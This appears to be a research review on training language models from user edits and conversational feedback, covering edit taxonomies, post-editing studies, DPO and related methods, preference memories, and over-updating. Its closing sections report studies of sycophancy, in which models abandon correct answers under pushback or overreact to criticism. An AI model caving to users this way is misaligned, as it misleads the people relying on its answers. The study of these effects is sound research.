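The classifier did worst on style, the category that matters most for learning what one person likes. It found only 7% of the style edits, largely because it had seen few examples. People also had trouble telling the categories apart. At least one annotator chose a different label for 1,023 of the 1,601 clarity edits, and about 30% of those labels were style. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.36 among crowd workers and rose to 0.50 after linguists relabelled the edits that had no majority.

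Researchers still use these categories, for instance in *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026). Current language models would probably classify edits better than a program from 2022. But when careful annotators disagree about an edit, there is no agreed label to check a model's answer against.

Neither list of intentions has a category for accidents. Yang and colleagues' list includes deliberate damage, but an annotator would probably label the loss of "signed" as simplification. In IteraTeR, it would count as a change of meaning. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of this research, notes that most studies assign one intention to each edit, although real edits can have several.

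The size of the labelled unit also matters. Yang and colleagues labelled whole revisions because someone who reorganises an article makes several changes that make sense only together. An email assistant needs smaller units, because a single revision can both change a deadline and add a missing word, and one label would not separate the two.

### What people change in a model's draft

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In the study, 81 people edited a language model's drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows, apologies and letters of condolence. Each participant edited four drafts, which the model wrote from the participant's own notes, and wrote two other texts unaided.

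The study was about style, and the notes were meant to cover the facts, but participants still reported correcting factual content in about 31% of the drafts. One edit replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". Other participants switched to British spelling or added religious language, including a phrase from a traditional Church of England eulogy. The spelling is probably a stable preference, but the religious language may be appropriate only for a funeral.

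Many edits were small changes in wording, such as "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help". The edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts. Some participants cut flowery language, while others added clichés. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) lists clichés among the faults that editing should remove from model prose, so anyone applying a general standard of good writing would have misjudged what the participants who added them wanted.

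A single edit can also combine a deliberate change with a slip. One draft of wedding vows included a promise of a home filled with "laughter, honesty, and curiosity". The participant replaced "curiosity" with "love" and accidentally deleted the full stop after it.

Telling a slip from a habit may require other samples of the person's writing. One participant added two lines that contained the word "anotjer" and two commas with no space after them. The missing spaces were a habit, since the same person had left out the space after all six commas in their unaided writing, but "anotjer" was almost certainly a slip. In the added lines alone, both look like careless typing. The unaided writing doesn't show whether the person would want an assistant to copy the habit.

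Participants invented the details in these texts and never sent them. People may check a real apology more carefully.

### Needless, missing and mistaken edits

Translators have edited machine output for decades, a practice they call post-editing, and some researchers have checked whether each change was needed. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, asked translation students to correct a machine translation of a 385-word English text into Finnish. The students were to fix errors of meaning and grammar and otherwise keep as much of the machine's text as possible. Koponen and Salmi then judged all 679 edits by five of the students:

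| | Result correct | Result incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Edit necessary | 377 | 20 |
| Edit unnecessary | 235 | 36 |

The other 11 edits combined necessary and unnecessary changes. Over-editing was common. Of the 679 edits, 271 (40%) were unnecessary, including 36 (about 5% of all edits) in which the student turned something correct into an error. Under-editing was rarer. The students attempted 397 necessary edits and left alone 36 words that needed a change, so they missed about 8% of the necessary changes (36 of 433).

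In a 2013 thesis summarised by Koponen and Salmi, de Almeida reported the same problems. Depending on the language, post-editors failed to make an essential change in 11% to 15% of the cases analysed. They made preferential changes, meaning changes to text that was already accurate and grammatical, in 16% to 25% of cases, and introduced new errors in about 5%.

Deletions were especially unreliable. Koponen and Salmi judged 70% of them unnecessary, and 10% removed information the translation needed, as deleting "signed" does.

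An unnecessary edit can still be deliberate. Koponen and Salmi counted a change as unnecessary if it only made the form of "you" consistent across sentences, because the students had instructions to edit lightly. Such edits waste a translation agency's time, but they may be the most informative ones for an assistant trying to learn one person's style. Almost anyone would correct a wrong deadline, while only some people would change "assistance" to "help".

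Editors of the same text also differ in how much they change. One of the five students edited 169 words and another only 89. The student who edited least accounted for more than half of the missed errors, so that student's untouched sentences were weaker evidence of approval than the other students'.

Editors who agree that something is wrong may still fix it differently. The machine translated the English phrase "unless you ask us not to" as something like "unless you ask us to be". The five students each corrected it differently. Three kept the verb "ask", one of them ungrammatically, and two switched to "forbid". They presumably all wanted to restore the original meaning, so an assistant that inferred a preference for the word "forbid" would be reading too much into the choice. *This translation is not too bad* (Koponen, 2013), an earlier study of 11 editors, called post-editing "inherently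 subjective" because people can express a meaning in more than one way.

People may make changes simply because they were asked to edit. In the blind study *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), raters edited both human and machine translations. For German into Italian, they changed more of the human segments than the machine ones, although the difference was not significant. Gao and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they used the language model GPT-4 to simulate a user. When told to edit a response, it always made changes, even if the response already met the user's preference, so they had to ask it first whether the response was satisfactory.

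### What edit distance measures

Researchers often use the amount of editing to judge a draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* treats a draft as more deficient the more a user changes it. It measures change by edit distance in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Translation researchers use a similar measure called HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate:

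HTER = number of word changes ÷ number of words in the edited text

Leaving punctuation aside, the edited email has nine words and three changes, which gives 3 ÷ 9 = 33%. If the person had kept "signed", the figure would have been 2 ÷ 10 = 20%, so the person's own slip makes the assistant's draft look considerably worse.

The score also depends on who edits. In Koponen and Salmi's study, the same translation scored 26% when one student edited it and 50% when another did. *DivEMT* (2022), which compares post-editing across several languages, reports that the amount of editing correlated poorly with automatic measures of translation quality.

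Edit distance may not match the number of decisions a person made. In Finnish, replacing one verb can require new endings on the nouns around it, so one decision produces several edits. Koponen and Salmi also suggest that the shortest correction isn't always the easiest to think of.

The measure's biggest limitation is that it ignores meaning. One alternative is to ask whether each version implies the other:

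| Change | Characters | Words | Does one version imply the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You may sign" to "You must sign" | 3 | 1 | The new one implies the old one |
| "Friday" to "Tuesday" | 4 | 1 | Neither implies the other |
| Deleting "signed" | 7 | 1 | The old one implies the new one |
| Adding "Hi" | 3 | 1 | Each implies the other |
| Swapping two 60-word paragraphs | Several hundred | Up to 120 | Usually each implies the other |

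Changing "may" to "must" turns a permission into an obligation, yet it is a one-word edit, just like adding "Hi". Swapping two paragraphs may change only the emphasis. HTER handles the swap better than ordinary edit distance because it counts moving a block of words as one change. Lan and colleagues describe newer methods that match passages by meaning, which helps with paraphrases and moved text.

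Comparing what each version implies shows that losing "signed" weakened the request, but not whether the person meant to weaken it. This comparison also treats "Hi" as no change, although tone may be what the person cares about.

Another approach represents each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces so that similar texts get similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

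similarity = (list A · list B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

The cosine similarity of the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. The meaning of this number depends on how the network was trained. An embedding of general meaning can place a sentence containing "may sign" close to one containing "must sign" because the two share a topic and nearly all their words.

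Baumler and colleagues used a style embedding, which is trained to give similar lists of numbers to texts by the same author. Given one of a participant's unaided texts, it picked out their other one from 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by guessing. But the embedding can't separate style from typing errors. The two lines containing "anotjer" raised the letter's similarity to that participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80, but only to 0.70 with the typing corrected.

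### How the draft influences the editor

The draft strongly influences what people leave in a text. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared edited machine translations with translations people had written from scratch. The edited ones showed the typical marks of translated language more strongly, including simpler wording and traces of the original language.

Baumler and colleagues found a similar effect with personal writing. For texts where participants rated their own style as most important, editing raised the average similarity to their unaided writing from 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered the similarity to model-written text from 0.73 to 0.69. The edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to the participants' own. They also resembled other participants' edited texts more than they resembled the same person's unaided writing.

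Participants rated their edited texts as representative of their style as the ones they wrote alone (p = 0.91). They may have missed the remaining traces of the model, or the embedding may have measured features they don't consider part of their style. They also wrote the unaided texts for different tasks, so the embedding comparison may understate how well they restored their own style.

Participants removed some traces of the model's style more often than others, partly because those traces were easier to recognise. They removed 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts, which many people associate with AI. They rarely changed "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding", although each of these words appeared at most once in everything they wrote unaided. An assistant that treated the edited letters as samples of the participants' own style would conclude that they like these words, even though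 the words came from the model.

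## How language models learn from text edits

Developers can use edits to train a language model to imitate the edited text, to prefer it to the draft, or to write drafts that need less editing. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues compare these three methods in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. An accidental change affects each method differently.

### Three uses of an edit

Imitation makes the edited texts as probable as possible:

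maximise the average of ln P(edited text)

A language model writes one token at a time, so training on the edited text teaches it to produce each token of that text after the ones before it. In the email to Priya, the edit cut "signed" from "please send me the signed contract". Training on the edited version makes "contract" more likely straight after "please send me the", which leaves less probability for "signed". The training formula doesn't include the draft, so nothing marks the missing word as a deletion.

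Preference training uses both versions. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of texts without first building a reward model. It compares the model in training with the original one:

score = τ × (ln [P(edited) ÷ original P(edited)] − ln [P(draft) ÷ original P(draft)])

maximise the average of ln [1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score))]

The number τ sets how strongly the method holds the model near the original. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the edited email and halved that of the draft. With τ = 0.5, the score is 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% probability that the person prefers the edited version. Most words appear in both versions, so their effects largely cancel out. The main differences are the greeting, the date and "signed", so training pushes the model away from "signed" just as it does from "Friday".

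The third method treats edit distance as a cost. One model learns to predict how much editing any draft will need, and the language model then learns by trial and error to write drafts that minimise:

predicted cost + τ × ln [P(draft) ÷ original P(draft)]

The nine-word draft email needed three word changes, an edit rate of 0.33. That number doesn't show which words caused the editing, so the predictor has to learn this by comparing many drafts.

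Suppose the original model always asks for a "signed" contract, and the person accidentally deletes that word in one email out of a hundred.

| Method | Evidence about "signed" | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 99 edited emails contain it and one doesn't | To leave it out about 1% of the time |
| Preference | One pair differs on the word, and the edited version lacks it | That leaving it out is better |
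| Cost | Accidental deletions add 0.01 words to the average cost | Nothing about drafts without the word |

A model trained to imitate the edited emails learns to drop "signed" about as often as the person does by mistake, so it will keep the word if it always writes the most likely next word. Preference training compares each draft with its edited version, so the 99 emails in which both contain "signed" provide no evidence for keeping it. The only evidence comes from the slip, which trains the model to drop a word the person meant to keep.

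Cost learning may be the safest of the three here. Misra and colleagues analyse a pessimistic version, which uses the highest cost that fits the data. If no drafts lack "signed", this version could assign a high cost to leaving the word out. But the calculation is impractical in most settings, and they did not test cost learning in their experiments.

### From edits to preferences

To prove that these methods work, Misra and colleagues need an assumption that connects how people edit with what they want. They call it the balance equation. For any two texts A and B:

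P(person edits A into B) ÷ P(person edits B into A) = ideal P(B) ÷ ideal P(A)

If someone changes "assistance" to "help" in 30% of drafts and "help" to "assistance" in 10%, the ideal model writes "help" three times as often. The ideal model is also the one that best trades off less editing against staying close to the original:

ideal P(text) is proportional to original P(text) × exp(−expected cost ÷ τ)

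Together, these two formulas produce a model of preference:

1. A and B can become a pair in two ways. The model writes A and the person turns it into B, or the model writes B and the person turns it into A.
2. The probability that B is the edited version is the probability of the first route divided by the total for both.
3. Substituting the two formulas above makes the original model's probabilities cancel out, which leaves:

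P(B is the edited version) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(cost of A − cost of B) ÷ τ))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, or the Bradley–Terry model, with lower cost in place of higher reward. The published formula omits the division by τ, so it is correct only when τ is 1. DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the derivation justifies using DPO on edits, even though a person wrote one text in each pair.

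The balance equation takes no account of why people edit. Suppose the original model leaves out "signed" in 1% of emails, and the person accidentally deletes it from 1% of the drafts that contain it. The result then depends on how often the person notices that the word is missing and adds it. If DPO has unlimited data and trains until it can't improve further, it ends up as follows:

| How often the person adds a missing "signed" | Pairs that favour leaving it out | Model leaves it out (τ = 1) | Model leaves it out (τ = 0.5) |
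|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 98% | 33% | 96% |

With the attentive person, the slips do almost no harm. Just over half of the relevant pairs favour the deletion, but only because far more drafts contain the word than omit it. DPO corrects for this by measuring change from the original model. With the inattentive person, DPO learns to leave out a word that the person always wants. Lowering τ makes this worse. Misra and colleagues used values of 0.1 and 0.5.

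Neither person fits the assumptions exactly. Drafts that include "signed" need less editing, so the ideal model should include it in more than 99% of emails. The balance equation instead gives 98.9% for the attentive person and 67% for the inattentive one. The mismatch is trivial for the attentive person, but for the inattentive one it means the guarantee for preference training doesn't apply.

Misra and colleagues also prove that the ideal model is a steady state of editing, meaning that if a person edited its drafts, individual texts would change but the overall mix of texts would stay the same. If people regularly make an incidental change and seldom reverse it, that change is part of the steady state, so more data won't remove it.

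The equation also fails when edits form a cycle. For the sake of variety, someone might tend to change "help" to "assist", "assist" to "support", and "support" back to "help", and no set of ideal probabilities fits all three habits. The paper's example of a person who satisfies the equation is someone whose final text, unlike a real editor's, doesn't depend on the draft.

### What more data can fix

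Imitation has an error that more data can't remove. The model learns to write what people produce after one round of editing, and people often stop before the text is as they would ideally like it. Misra and colleagues use γ for the smallest probability that a person turns a draft into the best possible text in one go. They show that one round of editing shrinks the distance to the ideal model at least by a factor of 1 − γ:

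distance after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before editing

The distance is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two models write every text with the same probability and 1 when they never write the same text. If the original model is 0.5 from the ideal, the edited texts are at most 0.1 from it when γ is 0.8, and at most 0.45 when γ is 0.1. With a long text, the chance of reaching the best version in one edit is tiny, so the guaranteed improvement is small.

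Developers can reduce this error by collecting edits to the new model's drafts and training again. With γ = 0.1, ten rounds would lower the limit from 0.5 to about 0.17 if each round had enough data. But slips accumulate over repeated rounds. If the inattentive person makes the edits and the model reproduces the mix of edited texts exactly, the share of emails without "signed" would rise from 1% to 2% after one round, 9.5% after ten and 26% after fifty.

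In theory, preference training has no such floor, because the edited text only has to be better than the draft. With enough data, it comes as close to the ideal model as required, if the balance equation holds and the pairs cover the kinds of text the trained model might write.

The guarantee for cost learning doesn't need the balance equation, but it needs more data when the cost is hard to predict or when the original model rarely writes what the person wants. If the ideal model always uses a certain style and the original uses it 1% of the time, one factor in the required amount of data is 100, compared with 10 if the original uses it 10% of the time.

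### Tests with strong and weak editors

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference training on two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails. A language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the editors using a list of preferences, such as bullet points and brevity, for each kind of source document. A "strong" editor applied every preference on the list, while a "weak" editor applied a random selection each time. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned from 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. It then wrote 200 new texts for a strong editor, whichever editor had supplied the training data.

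The experiments also included two combinations of the separate methods. The early ensemble trains one model on the imitation and preference objectives together. The late ensemble trains several models and chooses among them during use, favouring those whose drafts have needed less editing while still trying the others. The table gives the average number of word changes divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

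| Method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation depended on thorough editing. It reduced the amount of editing that summaries needed by over 40% when it learned from the strong editor, but barely at all when it learned from the weak one. On emails, preference training gave the same result with both editors. On summaries, it did worse than no training when the editor was strong, which the theory doesn't explain. One possible cause is that models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, although the researchers trimmed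 the repetitions before measuring how much editing was needed.

Both combinations were more dependable, staying within about 0.16 of the best method in every column, compared with 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for preference training. The pattern was similar when a different language model served as the editor in the test.

These experiments tested incomplete edits from a weak editor, but they didn't test accidental ones. The editor's instructions don't include deleting "signed" by mistake or lengthening an email as a side effect of softening it. Misra and colleagues ran no human study, so it's unknown how the methods would rank on edits from people who make such mistakes.

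### Writing the preference down in words

All three methods store what they learn in the model's weights, where nobody can read it. They also treat the new deadline and the new greeting alike, although only the greeting might be a habit. Gao and colleagues had earlier proposed a framework, PRELUDE, and a method, CIPHER, that leaves the model unchanged and records descriptions of the person's preferences in ordinary language. The person can read and correct these descriptions, and developers don't have to retrain a model for every user.

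CIPHER handles each request as follows:

1. It turns the request into an embedding and finds the most similar past requests, typically five.
2. A language model combines the preferences stored with those requests into one description.
3. The assistant writes a draft using that description, and the person edits it.
4. If the edit distance is no more than a threshold δ, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, a language model writes a new description that best explains the edit.

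The threshold helps prevent a language model that must explain a very small edit from inferring that the person has no preferences, when the draft actually met them. But δ applies to the edit as a whole. With a threshold of one word, CIPHER would ignore an accidental deletion of "signed" if it were the only change, but it would also ignore a deliberate change from "may" to "must". The email to Priya has three changes, so it would exceed the threshold, and the description might be "friendly greeting, concise wording", where "concise wording" would come from the accidental deletion.

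Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds with GPT-4 as the simulated user. The table shows the total edit distance in tokens for the best version of each method on each task.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all requests, updated each round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown to the model | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
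| True preference given to the model | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by nearly a third on summaries and by 73% on emails. Using a single description of preferences for all documents did worse on summaries than not learning at all, probably because it applied preferences for one kind of document to another. In the version of CIPHER that did best on summaries, the descriptions matched the right kind of document better than the other four in only 48% of rounds, compared with 20% for guessing.

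In a human evaluation, three people edited 20 summaries to fit preferences that the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from a model that was given the true preference. People therefore still edited some summaries when the model had a correct description of the preference.

CIPHER separates preferences by the kind of request, but does not test whether an edit was a one-off. If someone softens a greeting because last week's email caused offence, CIPHER may retrieve "warm, apologetic tone" for the next similar email. Combining five preference descriptions could dilute the mistake, but the method does not require a preference to recur before the assistant uses it.

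PROSE, a later method introduced in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), infers preferences from a person's own writing. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes it as extending CIPHER's setup to richer preferences. Writing samples avoid a weakness of edits, which can leave the assistant's mistakes in place. In one test, a simulated user who wanted a style for young children rewrote a draft about hot dogs but kept the question-and-answer format that the assistant had wrongly chosen. A learner could easily mistake that format for the user's preference. However, writing samples require more work from users, and *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that making people write summaries from scratch would probably worsen their experience.

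*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that coordinates people by email and separates edits to style from edits to content. It instructs a language model to describe edits to format and style, along with the stage of the task, and to answer that no learning is needed for changes such as specific dates. With Priya's email, the assistant would learn from "Hi" and ignore "Tuesday". It should also ignore the loss of "signed" if the language model classed the word as content. But it would learn from "Hi" even if the greeting was a one-off apology, and it would miss a lasting preference about content, such as always asking for a signed copy.

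Two systems store more about each preference. *TellOnce* (2026) turns explicit corrections to coding agents into rules with a defined scope, which later feedback can revise. *HabitusMem* (2026) records how credible each preference is, where it applies, and whether the person has changed or withdrawn it. In its example, an assistant ordering dinner uses the person's bland diet and the hospital address for late shifts. It keeps a one-off request for oat milk in memory but doesn't apply it. On two benchmarks, *HabitusMem* was the most accurate compact memory for personalised answers and the most consistent for personalised tool use.

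Such records suit an ambiguous edit like "Hi", because the assistant can store it without acting on it yet. They don't help with a slip unless something marks the slip as doubtful. Marking slips is easier for TellOnce, which starts from what people explicitly tell the agent, than for a system that has to explain every difference between two texts.

### Corrections in conversation

People often tell the model what to change instead of editing the draft themselves. A message such as "No, Tuesday" names only the intended change, so it should be a cleaner signal than an edit. Researchers disagree about whether models can learn much from such messages.

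*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. Feedback made up more than half of people's messages later in conversations, and most of it was negative. Praise could be misleading because some people praised a model for going along with harmful requests.

One experiment tested whether the content of complaints was useful. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers that people had complained about, once using the complaint and once answering the original request from scratch. Smaller models were then trained to imitate each set of rewrites. Compared with the from-scratch rewrites, using the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test with 80 short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. With WildChat data, Mistral-7B scored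 31.8 on WildBench after training on the rewrites that used complaints and 51.7 after training on those written from scratch.

One explanation, Liu and colleagues suggest, is that the training taught models to guess at unstated wishes instead of following clear instructions. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on the original request paired with a vegan recipe teaches the model to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Errors in finding the feedback may also have contributed. In a test on fully labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages their program identified as feedback were correct, and it found only 36% of all feedback messages.

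*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) got better results by using complaints to identify bad answers. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 12% of the conversations in its data and satisfaction in 5%. The method uses the answer a user complained about as the rejected text in a DPO pair. The model being trained writes the preferred text after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. The method repeats this as the model changes.

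A 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and its win rate on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, rose from 38% to 47%. A method that used answers people liked as the preferred texts lowered the WildBench score to 37.9. However, the disappointing answers came from older ChatGPT models, so some of the gain may have come from steering the newer model away from an older model's writing, regardless of what people had complained about. The comparisons with other methods don't separate this effect from the effect of learning from the complaints.

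The most direct reply to Liu and colleagues is *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026). They planted errors in good answers, sometimes by deleting crucial details. For example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A language model then tried to improve each answer, with or without feedback explaining the problem. They repeated the test with complaints from real conversations.

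| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this benefit because they used language models to judge the results. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that version 55% of the time if the larger model was correcting planted errors, and 34% of the time if it was addressing real complaints. Judges tended to overlook the repaired detail and reward changes in style. The same judge might also miss that an email no longer asks for a signed contract.

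The evidence from real complaints is weaker than that from planted errors. A separate language model classified each problem as fixed or not, and its agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. The model's input also included the feedback, so its classifications could reflect whether an answer followed the complaint rather than whether the answer improved.

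The two sides also measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint helps a model repair the answer the user complained about, but they trained no models. Liu and colleagues tested whether learning from complaints improves answers to new questions from other people. Judges that overlook repairs could explain why the rewrites that used complaints lost in direct comparisons. That explanation is less convincing for the large drop on WildBench, where the trained models answered new questions and had no complaint to address.

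Part of the answer may be to select which feedback to learn from. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each complaint would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and kept only the 47.9% classified as applying to everyone. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications. This filter would remove the request for a vegan recipe from general training, though the request might be worth keeping for a personal assistant. The filter doesn't determine whether a person wants vegan recipes every time or only for tonight's guest.

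### Which words to blame

People who edit a draft or complain about an answer rarely object to every word. But standard DPO weights every token of the rejected text equally, as *GAW-PO* (2026) points out. Several recent methods give different tokens different weights.

*TD-DPO* (2026) finds the smallest set of edits that turns the rejected text into the preferred one. It gives the edited tokens in the rejected text a weight above 1 and the shared tokens a weight below 1. If the weights were 1.5 and 0.5 and each word were one token, "signed" and "Friday" would each have 1.5 ÷ 6.5 = 23% of the total weight in Priya's email, up from 11% under standard DPO. Because the method gives more weight to everything the person changed, it doubles the influence of the slip. The method is intended for training a model not to be sycophantic in clinical conversations about autism. The extra weight is reasonable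 there, because a few critical edits separate the good answer from the bad one, but it is riskier with everyday edits.

GAW-PO lowers the weight of rejected tokens when penalising them would probably interfere with preferred behaviour, and it never raises a weight above the standard one. The lower weight could protect "signed" if the estimate included other emails where the person had kept the word. *PORT* (2026) assumes that some preference pairs are wrong. It looks for token weights that make training on noisy pairs give the same result as training on clean ones, and it recalculates them as the model changes.

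Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the model itself work out which words a follow-up message concerns. The method scores each token in the model's answer by how much the message changes the token's probability:

token score = ln [P(token, given the message) ÷ P(token, without the message)]

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose the person replies to the draft for Priya with "It should be Tuesday." If that message lowers the probability of "Friday" from 50% to 1%, the word's score is ln(0.01 ÷ 0.5) = −3.9. If "signed" has a probability of 60% with or without the message, its score is zero. An unrelated follow-up, such as a multiplication question after a request for an email, produced scores close to zero throughout.

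Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.3 to 51.9. Training it on the same number of randomly chosen conversations raised that score to 50.7, but its score on difficult maths and coding questions fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. The method therefore worked fairly well with irrelevant messages in the data, but better when the conversations were selected for feedback.

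The method also adapted quickly to simulated individuals. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated person's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new preference. This speed helps when someone has really changed their mind, but the method has no separate check for temporary requests. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that it can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

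The same scoring could apply to edits, with the edited text in place of the message, but it would lose much of its advantage. A model given the edited email to Priya would assign lower probability to both "Friday" and "signed", because the edited email contains neither word. The slip would then count against "signed", as it does in standard DPO.

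## Over-updating: when a learner changes too much after a correction

A learner has over-updated if it changes more than the correction justifies. The justified change is the one an ideal reasoner would make by applying Bayesian updating to the correction, with an accurate estimate of how often the person is wrong.

Suppose an assistant is 80% confident that a meeting is on Friday, and a colleague who is right about dates 70% of the time says it is on Tuesday. If those are the only possible days, multiplying the assistant's confidence in each day by the chance that the colleague would say "Tuesday" gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for Friday and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for Tuesday. The assistant should therefore still be 63% confident in Friday (0.24 / 0.38). If it drops to 37%, it has moved 43 points instead of 17, and will now write "Tuesday". If the colleague were right 95% of the time, the assistant's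 confidence in Friday should fall to 17%, so a drop to 37% would be too small.

No amount of change is excessive in itself. People are usually reliable about their own deadlines and tastes, so a large change is often right when they correct those. They are less reliable about arithmetic, so a large change is less often right there. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By that standard, a learner that believes a trustworthy expert has not over-updated, even if the expert turns out to be wrong.

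### Three forms and how to measure them

| Form | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too large a change | Actual change ÷ ideal change | Confidence in Friday falls by 43 points instead of 17: 43 ÷ 17 = 2.5 |
| A change to the wrong feature | Share of the change that falls on features the person did not mean to change | A push meant only to lower the cup adds 0.30 to the lowness weight and 0.15 to the tilt weight: 0.15 ÷ 0.45 = 33% |
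| A change in too many situations | Change in behaviour where the correction does not apply | After the edit to "Hi Priya", the share of emails to strangers that begin with "Hi" rises from 10% to 60%: 50 points |

Overestimating β produces the first form, and the unintended learning in robot studies is the second. A learner can pass two of these tests and fail the third. For example, an assistant might learn the right amount about greetings from the email to Priya but apply the lesson too widely and greet a judge with "Hi".

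All three measures have weaknesses. The ratio is unreliable when the ideal change is close to zero, because even a tiny actual change then produces a very large ratio. The difference in points is safer there. The share of change on the wrong feature can be calculated only if the experimenter knows what the person meant, which is why robot studies usually tell participants what to correct. For the third form, the ideal spread is sometimes above zero. For example, someone who greets Priya informally is probably a little more likely to greet strangers that way too.

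### How far criticism moves a language model

Early tests counted how often language models reversed their answers when challenged. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) recounts the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a simple "Are you sure?" and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Sharma and colleagues traced this tendency to give in to users, known as sycophancy, partly to biases in the human preferences used for training. But these counts don't show how much change the challenge justified.

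Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made that comparison directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city, and they calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. A second prompt then reported another language model's answer and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also showed or hid Gemma's first answer. They tested each of the 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

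When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time. An ideal reasoner switches only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma switched at least half the time below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
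| 70% | 70% | 96% |

With two options, an adviser that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement justified no change. Gemma would have switched some answers anyway, because it answered again without seeing its first choice. This objection applies less to the confidence figures. Without advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was almost exactly what it should have been, but after opposing advice it was 30 points too low. On average, opposing advice changed its confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount, and agreeing advice changed it by 1.095 times the ideal amount.

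Showing Gemma its first answer had the opposite effect. It switched only 39.2% of the time when the adviser disagreed, and its final confidence in its first answer was about 9 points too high. Gemma still overreacted to criticism, at 2.0 times the ideal after subtracting the confidence boost from seeing its answer, but that boost more than offset the overreaction. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, showing it made no significant difference.

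Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest two errors with opposite effects, so the balance between them could change with the wording of a prompt. Because the earlier answer is visible in an ordinary conversation, the results don't mean that chatbots always change too much under criticism. The adviser in the study was also another model with a stated accuracy, whereas users rarely say how often they are right.

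### Pushback on newer models

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven recent models with about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each conversation contained an answer the model had already given, one line of pushback, and a request to answer again. A matched control omitted the pushback, so the researchers could subtract the answer changes that would have happened without it.

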